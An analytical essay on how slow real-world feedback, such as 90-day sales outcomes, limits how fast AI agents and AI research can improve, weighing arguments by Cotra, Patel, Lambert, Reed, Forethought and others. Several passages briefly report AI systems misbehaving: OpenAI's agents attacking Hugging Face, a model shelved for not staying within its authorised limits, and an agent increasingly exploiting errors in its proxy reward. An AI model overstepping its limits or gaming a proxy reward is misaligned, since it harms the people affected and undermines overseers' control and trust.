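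The model describes small gains in AI research, so applying it to deployment is an inference, and a weak one for the sales agent. Unlike a better research agent, which can help build its successor, a better sales agent helps the next version only a little, by selling more. If its win rate is 20% instead of 10%, each result carries up to 0.72 bits of information instead of 0.47, and the extra revenue could pay for more copies, but these effects are probably too weak to make R greater than 1. The sales agent could still improve steadily, without each gain making the next one easier. The 154-day figure better fits an AI system that designs experiments for AI research and waits 90 days for each result.

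### Cotra's effective horizon length

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made an earlier attempt to estimate how much slow feedback would hold back AI. Cotra's report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computing it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy. In one approach, the amount was roughly

F × H × K × P^α

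P is the number of weights in the model, F is the computing it uses per second of its own thinking time, and K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from existing models. H, the effective horizon length, is the average amount of experience, measured in the same thinking time, needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Doubling H doubles the computing needed for training.

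H differs from feedback latency. If a sale takes 90 days but the agent works on it for only three hours in total, the sale contributes three hours of experience. Training would then need about 10,800 times as much computing as it would for a task that gives feedback every second. H would be longer still if the agent needed many noisy results to judge one change. The formula does not count the days spent waiting for the customer.

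Cotra's forecast put the arrival of such AI around the 2050s, which many people now consider too late. According to the essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the main error was assuming that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. The horizon length made little difference to the forecast because the shortest and longest assumptions roughly cancelled out.

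This doesn't show whether the idea was right. The essay compares Cotra's horizons with the task lengths that METR measures, but a model can learn to do hour-long tasks from much shorter ones, so its success at long tasks doesn't show how much experience it needed to learn each lesson. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, which came out of work at Epoch, tentatively concludes that the idea can't be used in practice to estimate the computing needed for transformative AI. Horizons are hard to measure accurately, and developers can save computing by training on easy tasks before hard ones. Early signals and value functions add to the problem because they let an agent start learning before it finishes a task.

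### Safety checks take time too

The length of a cycle includes the time spent on checks, which affects fast loops far more than slow ones. Adding a day of safety tests to a five-hour cycle reduces the number of cycles from 1,752 a year to about 302. Adding a day to the sales agent's 97-day cycle barely changes the number. A company can therefore add thorough checks most easily where outcomes are slow.

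Pauses have the same effect. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused for two weeks the RL training of its latest models intended for deployment. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August. A five-hour loop would lose 67 cycles in a two-week pause. The sales company's 97-day cycle would grow to at most 111 days, and might not grow at all if the pause happened while customers were still deciding.

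A cycle can also end without a new release if the model fails a check. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Dividing 365 days by the cycle time therefore gives the maximum number of improved versions in a year, and a careful developer will release fewer.

### Fast updates with slow corrections

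Most companies would probably combine fast and slow signals. If the sales company trains on early signals every week and refits the proxy once a quarter, its rate of improvement depends on how much of each weekly gain shows up in actual sales.

Suppose each weekly update raises the predicted win rate by 1.3%, enough to double it in a year. In the first week after a correction, the whole gain is real. The real share then falls by 10 percentage points a week as the agent increasingly exploits errors in the proxy. The 11th update achieves nothing, and later ones do harm. If corrections come every 13 weeks, the agent makes as much real progress each quarter as it would in 5.2 weeks of entirely real gains. Its win rate rises by about 32% in a year instead of doubling as predicted.

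If the company stopped updating the agent after ten weeks and waited for the sales results, the agent's performance would rise by about 34% in a year. An intermediate result that arrived every four weeks and was reliable enough to correct the proxy would help much more. The agent would then make the equivalent of 3.4 good weeks of progress every four weeks, and its performance would rise by about 80% in a year.

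These numbers are invented, and a real proxy might fail much sooner or last much longer. The company can measure the decline by randomly assigning customers to a few of the weekly versions and keeping those versions in use until the customers' deals close. If the tenth weekly version sells no better than the fifth, the company should correct its proxy before making more updates.

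## Whether slow feedback limits general AI progress

The sales company's agent can improve only as fast as real sales correct its early signals. AI forecasters disagree about whether slow feedback similarly limits AI progress as a whole. Some expect AI systems to gain most of their future ability by working in the economy, where slow outcomes would hold them back. Others expect them to improve mainly by doing AI research inside data centres, and then to learn everything else quickly.

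### Learning every job at once

In an essay published by the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel argued that language models are less useful than they look because they don't get better with practice. His human editors notice small things and improve over months, while a model loses what it learned when the session ends. He compared leaving notes for the next session to teaching the saxophone by letting each student play once and then write instructions for the next student. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn white-collar jobs as easily as a person does.

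Patel expects rapid change after that, because copies of a model can pool what they learn. One model would in effect be learning every job in the economy, and it might become a superintelligence, far more capable than people at almost everything, without further improvements to its algorithms. He calls this a broadly deployed intelligence explosion. In December 2025, Patel took up a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could learn on the job and send what they learned to a central model, which would train on it in batches.

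In December, Patel expected diminishing returns from extra copies and continued fierce competition, but he has since become more confident that the leading company would benefit most. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he argues that a model updated daily from millions of work sessions would attract more users, whose work would improve it further. A company that held back its best model would miss that experience. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, so it would have missed four months of learning from deployment.

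How much such a gap matters depends on how quickly feedback arrives. A five-hour loop like Composer's completes 576 cycles in the four months the sales company takes to complete one. Even with daily updates, most of the customers in the previous day's conversations won't decide for weeks. Patel reacts almost at once to the work in his own examples, such as tidying transcripts and choosing video clips. His forecast is most convincing for work of that kind.

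Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel, thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. He sees no reason RL couldn't do the same. He thinks AI systems learn less from each experience than people do and judge their own work less reliably, but are improving at both. An agent that could judge its own sales conversations wouldn't need to wait 90 days to learn from them. But its judgement would be another proxy signal, which only real sales could correct.

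Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is less hopeful about RL on tasks whose results take hours or days. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, he wrote in mid-2025 that developers were training on attempts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, while the tasks people hoped to reach would take 1 million to 100 million. Longer attempts give a model more ways to exploit the reward unnoticed. RL has also relied on many parallel tries at similar problems, which become harder to arrange as the problems get harder. Lambert was only slightly pessimistic, because simple methods had already worked better than expected in mathematics and coding. The 2026 FlashNext-RL run allowed attempts of up to 131,072 tokens, just above the range Lambert gave for mid-2025.

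Lambert also disputes how much continual learning matters. He regards it as a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule, but argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that AI can continue on its present path without it. A model that looks up a user's past corrections can avoid repeating a mistake even if its weights never change. If he is right, AI can still improve in other ways even if slow feedback holds back continual learning.

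### Practice that only the world can give

Reed argues that automated AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence in most fields, because models get good at what they practise. Written code is the work itself, but most text about other work only describes it. Training a model on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Reed guesses that without the internet, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours creating the data needed to train coding agents, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now. Better sample efficiency can't help if the relevant data don't exist, and a laboratory cut off from real work can't tell whether its new model does that work better.

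Reed's argument combines two obstacles. AI companies lack suitable records, and nobody can know how customers will respond to something new until someone tries it. AI companies could address the first obstacle by buying firms' emails, contracts and recorded calls, or by paying people to record more. Only the second forces an agent to learn one round at a time. Reed concedes that his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

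*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that the way people adopt technology limits how fast AI can progress. As Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their account, researchers invent methods, developers turn them into products, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Researchers and developers need feedback from users to make further progress. In slides for a World Bank event, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. He notes that 40% of American adults were using generative AI at the time, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

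Narayanan and Kapoor separately point out, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, that firms need time to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation before a new AI ability affects the economy. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, they add that their thesis would hold even if AI systems could improve themselves. Economic effects could be slow even if AI ability grew very fast, so slow effects would not show that slow feedback was limiting AI itself.

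Prospect's main example of slow learning is the self-driving car, which took decades, and it attributes the delay to the many unusual situations on the road. But it is usually clear within seconds whether a car handled a situation well, so feedback latency was not the main problem. If a dangerous situation occurs once in 10 million miles and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 cars will meet it about once every two years, while a fleet of 10,000 will meet it about 50 times a year. A company can't put 10,000 cars on the road until they are safe, so it has to learn about rare dangers with a small fleet. Self-driving is therefore a better guide to medicine, where mistakes can also be dangerous, than to sales, where an agent can lose nine deals in ten and still be worth deploying.

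According to a comment in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan expects artificial general intelligence only after people have used AI extensively in the real world. He would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, because it would show that developers could prepare a model for varied work in advance. But nobody specified which tasks the assistant must do, so people can disagree about whether today's agents pass this test.

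Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts that experiments and institutions limit what intelligence can speed up, but thinks a great deal is possible within those limits. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he forecast that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in about a decade, a speed-up of five to ten times. If a share w of a process is unavoidable waiting and AI does the rest k times faster, then

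speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / k)

AI could speed up a process tenfold only if unavoidable waits take up no more than 10% of the present time, even if it did everything else instantly. If two of a new drug's 10.5 years of trials and review are follow-up that nobody can shorten, those two years are 19% of the total, so the largest possible speed-up is about fivefold.

That limit applies to each individual drug. With AI, companies might test ten times as many drugs at once and get far more approved each decade, if they could find enough patients. Amodei's forecast is plausible if most biological progress consists of separate discoveries, but much less so if each discovery depends on the results of the previous one's trial.

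### Improving the learning method first

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the most detailed case that slow feedback won't limit AI progress for long. In its scenario, AI first matches people at AI research and then improves its own software very rapidly inside a data centre. The improved software reaches the same ability with less computing and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. One result would be a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. AI would then need only a few months of real-world data, and in competitive industries it would learn to automate most work within about a year.

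Forethought accepts that a lack of data would slow the software improvement. Today's models learn current methods from millions of human-written explanations and examples, which would not exist for a method that AI had just invented. Once AI surpasses the best human work, it would also have to create its own examples of anything better. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the improvement takes.

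The plan depends on a new learning method because larger models are unlikely to be enough. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The standard formula for a language model's prediction error is

error = E₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

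where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so the third could grow to take its place without raising the total. Patel calculates that this would reduce the data needed only about tenfold, which is far too little to match people. He also doubts the plan to automate AI research first. In December, Patel called it very implausible that automated researchers without a child's basic ability to learn would discover how to give it to machines.

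It is also uncertain whether AI research will speed itself up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, estimates how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure ability on Epoch's Capabilities Index and estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points. They also assume that algorithms have improved in proportion to research effort. Progress then accelerates without extra people or computing if

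x × 6.5 > 1

where x is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point. The threshold is therefore about 15% a point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using a recent Claude model. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is 4^(1/16) − 1, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration, especially since they think the fourfold figure is too high. But they also think that the gain per point is rising. With the same 9% average, the first eight points could have added only 1% each and the last eight almost 18% each, which is above the threshold.

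The calculation leaves out the slower loops, in which better AI earns more money and gathers more data from its work. Patel's forecast depends on the data loop. The calculation also leaves out waiting time, which in Burtsev's model limits how fast even a strong loop can grow. Cunningham and colleagues do show that the abilities AI needs for its own research could accelerate while its broader abilities lag, as Reed expects. They add that such a system might then discover a highly sample-efficient method of learning during deployment, as Forethought expects.

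### What 300 years of recordings would contain

Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience of that job. The arithmetic is right, since 4,000 months is 333 years. But each recording lasts only four months. If people's actions are spread evenly over 120 days, the share whose outcomes also appear in the recordings is (120 − L) / 120, where L is the feedback latency in days.

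| Outcome | Latency | Actions with a recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Merge of a pull request | 4 hours | Over 99% |
| Customer's decision | 90 days | 25% |
| Code that lasts half a year | 180 days | None |
| Approval of a new drug | 10.5 years | None |

Recording a million people would give the same percentages.

The missing outcomes may not matter much if AI only has to copy competent people. A salesperson with 20 years' experience has already learned from many slow outcomes, and a recording shows the resulting habits. A model could learn those habits without waiting to see whether customers buy, although it would also pick up useless ones, because the recordings don't show which habits win sales. To become better than the people it copied, it would need outcomes. Forethought mainly discusses how soon AI could automate existing work, while Reed mainly discusses how soon it could far exceed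 people at that work. Both could be right if AI reaches human level quickly and then improves more slowly.

Researchers could also add the outcomes to the recordings later. They would know the result of every recorded 90-day deal after seven months and every one-year outcome after 16 months. Company records of earlier work could shorten that wait. But when the trained model does something nobody in the recordings did, researchers have to wait for a new outcome.

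### Whether learning methods transfer from digital tasks

Forethought distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced networks that mastered each game. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was developed for text but also works for images and sound. Similarly, people can learn abstract mathematics even though human learning evolved among hunters. AI developers could test for transfer deliberately by developing a method on coding and mathematics, trying it on computer games, accounting software and government IT systems, and changing it until it worked on all of them.

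These examples show that a method can transfer from one subject to another, but not that it can transfer from fast feedback to slow feedback. AlphaZero learned the result of every Go game as soon as the game ended, and nothing outside the game, such as a rival supplier or a budget cut, could have affected that result. Developers who choose methods by their results on tasks with fast feedback may also discard something that tasks with slow feedback need, such as value functions.

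Developers could build digital tasks with late and misleading outcomes, as Bansal and colleagues did with their simulated wholesaler. But these tasks would still depend on a simulation of how people behave, and Reed argues that a laboratory without a varied set of real problems can't tell which of two learning methods is better.

Researchers could fairly test Forethought's argument by taking a method developed entirely on digital tasks and applying it, unchanged, to several real jobs with slow outcomes. If the method learned as much from each outcome as skilled people in those jobs do, the argument would be much stronger. The test would take at least as long as the outcomes do, but researchers could start with outcomes that take 90 days.

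### Fewer rounds or less data in each round

Better sample efficiency could reduce the number of examples an agent needs without reducing the minimum number of updates. In the earlier batch-size example, the sales agent needed 30 quarterly updates. It would have needed 10 even with unlimited data, and it needed the other 20 because it had only 50,000 deals per update. A learning method that needed a tenth as many deals would cut those 20 updates to 2, for a total of 12 quarters. Even a method that needed almost no data would take 10 quarters if the minimum stayed the same. A method that cut both the deals needed and the minimum number of updates to a tenth would take 3 quarters (1 + 2).

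The minimum could plausibly fall. An ordinary update changes the probability of each message only slightly. A person who read the records of 100 lost deals might realise that customers feared being tied to a long contract, and redesign the whole offer at once. A learner that understood why deals failed could likewise make a change in one round that would otherwise take several. It could also use knowledge from other jobs to get through stages of a sale that it had never practised.

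But understanding can't always replace a round of feedback. In the hardest tasks that Huang and colleagues analysed, any learner has to get through the early stages before it can observe the later ones.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how sample efficiency affects the number of rounds a learner needs. Researchers could measure this fairly cheaply by giving several learners the same simulated tasks, releasing results only at the end of each round, and counting the rounds each learner needed to reach a fixed standard. If the learners that needed the fewest examples also needed far fewer rounds, slow feedback would be a much weaker limit than the sales agent's 30 quarters suggest.

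### How much valuable work has slow outcomes

Nobody seems to have measured how much slow feedback limits AI progress across the economy, and many of the examples in the debate concern other obstacles. Patel describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. Feedback on this task can be fast, since a colleague could correct a mistake at once. The work is hard to automate because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a separate training programme for every such task would cost more than it saved. Greenblatt thinks that for most useful tasks, AI systems are limited by something other than their ability to learn on the job.

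Patel himself points out that many office tasks are common enough for developers to train models on them in advance, and that AI companies' revenue suggests such training is very valuable. An expert can give feedback on a spreadsheet or a legal document the same day. AI could therefore automate a lot of work before slow feedback became the main problem.

A long delay is also harmless if an early signal predicts the outcome well, as it did in the employment study by Athey and colleagues but not in the heart-drug trial. A useful survey would take a sample of recent decisions by people in many occupations and ask them when they would know whether each decision was right and how often early signs had misled them before. Weighting the answers by pay would give a rough estimate of how much valuable work depends on slow outcomes.

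If decisions with slow feedback were confined to certain jobs, AI could keep improving at everything else. But they could limit progress overall if every project included one, such as choosing which product to develop. AI research may involve such decisions, because an experiment can finish overnight but a laboratory may not know for years whether it chose the right line of research. Forethought's scenario requires AI to become good at both running experiments and choosing lines of research.

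### Whether firms will share their records

Many companies' own data protect them from competitors, and Forethought notes that AI suppliers currently win business customers by promising never to train on those data. It expects this to change for two reasons. An AI company could pay a firm, perhaps in shares, more for its data than the firm expects to earn in future profits, because a model trained on the data would be useful across the economy. An AI company could also train a model that only that firm may use. Once one firm in a competitive industry had adopted such a model, its rivals would find it hard not to do the same.

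Patel expects AI companies to apply pressure as well. They might give discounts to firms that let models train on their work, and deny their best models to firms that refuse. Small firms could also find it hard to stay separate because a set of weights runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. Patel estimates that one person using a private version might need over 100 times as much computing for each request. Reed thinks that firms with valuable records have more power than they realise, and that AI companies may respond by entering industries themselves.

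Exclusive models would learn more slowly because they couldn't pool experience. If 100 firms like the sales company shared their deals, the same calculation would give 10 + 0.2 quarters instead of 30, but learning would still take ten rounds.

These forecasts could be checked against the contracts between AI companies and their business customers. The most informative details would be the share of business use that customers allow AI companies to train on, what the AI companies pay for it, and whether the permission covers outcomes. A firm could share every message its agent sent and still withhold the results an AI company would need to learn from those messages, because signed contracts, cancelled orders and refunds are recorded in the firm's own systems.
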